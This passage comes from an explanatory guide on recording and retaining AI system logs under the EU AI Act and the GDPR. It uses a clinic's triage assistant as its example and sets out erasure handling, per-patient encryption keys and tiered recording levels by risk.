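| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | The deployer, which uses the system | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

If the clinic bought its assistant from a software company, that company would be the provider and the clinic would be the deployer. Each only has to keep the logs it controls, so their contract should settle who holds which logs.

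The European Commission's *Article 12* page requires the ability to record events "over the lifetime of the system", but doesn't oblige anyone to keep each log that long. The events must be relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the system after its release and supervising its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. These include the times of each use and the input that led to a match. For other systems, it doesn't specify whether the log must include prompts and replies. A log without them could hardly have revealed the risk to Mrs Hale, so a clinic has a good argument for recording them.

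Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires logs to be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for stand-alone high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case. The trade association Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The first date would normally apply to an emergency triage system,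 but the second might apply if the system is part of a regulated medical device.

### Keeping and deleting the same run

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already restricts the recording of personal data. Its data minimisation principle limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose. Its storage limitation principle forbids keeping data in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. People can also ask an organisation to erase their data. Health data get extra protection.

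The possibility of needing a conversation one day is therefore a poor reason to keep every conversation forever. The clinic can defend keeping full contents for 30 days to investigate wrong medical answers, because that policy has a specific purpose and a time limit.

The two laws conflict less than they seem to. The GDPR's right to erasure doesn't cover data that an organisation must keep by law, and the AI Act's retention rule applies unless data protection law requires otherwise. The clinic can avoid most of the remaining conflict by separating the events it must keep from the text it can delete.

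Suppose the log duties already applied to the clinic, and Mrs Hale asked for the deletion of her data two months after the run. The clinic could proceed as follows:

1. It checks whether it still needs the text, for instance because of an investigation or a legal claim. If so, it locks the text away from all other uses and tells her why it is keeping it.
2. Otherwise it deletes the prompt, passages, tool results and reply.
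3. It keeps the event record, with a random identifier instead of her name, until the six months are over. The record shows when the run took place, which versions and tools it used, and which checks passed.
4. It then deletes the event record as well, unless the system's purpose justifies a longer period.

The event record remains personal data if the clinic can still connect the identifier to Mrs Hale, so it needs protection for as long as the clinic keeps it. Other laws usually require the clinic to keep her medical record for years, and anything in the run that affected her treatment belongs in that record.

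The clinic also has to be able to delete every copy of a patient's text. Copies may remain in backups, and the text may share a file with thousands of other runs. One solution is to encrypt each patient's text with a separate key and destroy that key on request, which makes every copy unreadable at once.

If a tamper-evident log includes the full text in its hash chain, deleting that text leaves an entry that nobody can verify. If the chain contains only a keyed hash and the text is stored elsewhere, the clinic can delete the text and still show that nobody has altered the order of events. An investigator would then know that a reply existed at that point in the run, but could no longer read it.

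### Three levels of recording

How much to record, like the threshold for releasing an answer, depends on the harm an unexplained error could do. The settings below are a suggested starting point, since no standard prescribes them. A team should adjust the retention periods to how quickly its users report errors and to applicable laws. At every level, the metadata includes the model versions, tool calls, timings and check results.

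| | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Summarising public web pages | Support bot that can issue small refunds | Medication orders, large payments, urgent triage |
| Metadata | Every run, for 30 days | Every run, for 90 days | Every run, for at least six months |
| Contents | A random 5% and any run a user reports, for 14 days | Every run, for 30 days | Every run, for as long as errors usually take to surface |
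| Privacy | Redact before storing | Redact names and account numbers, store contents separately | Keep the evidence unredacted, encrypt it with a key per person, store it separately |
| Who can read contents | The development team | Support investigators, for a stated reason | Named investigators, with a record of every access |
| Checks before release | Simple code checks | Code checks on every refund and every claim of a completed action | Code checks on every action, plus a person's approval where waiting is safe |
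| Checks afterwards | A small random sample | All flagged runs and a random sample | All flagged runs, a larger random sample and every reported error |
| If the record can't be saved | Continue and alert an operator | Answer questions but hold refunds | Block the action, except for fixed emergency advice |
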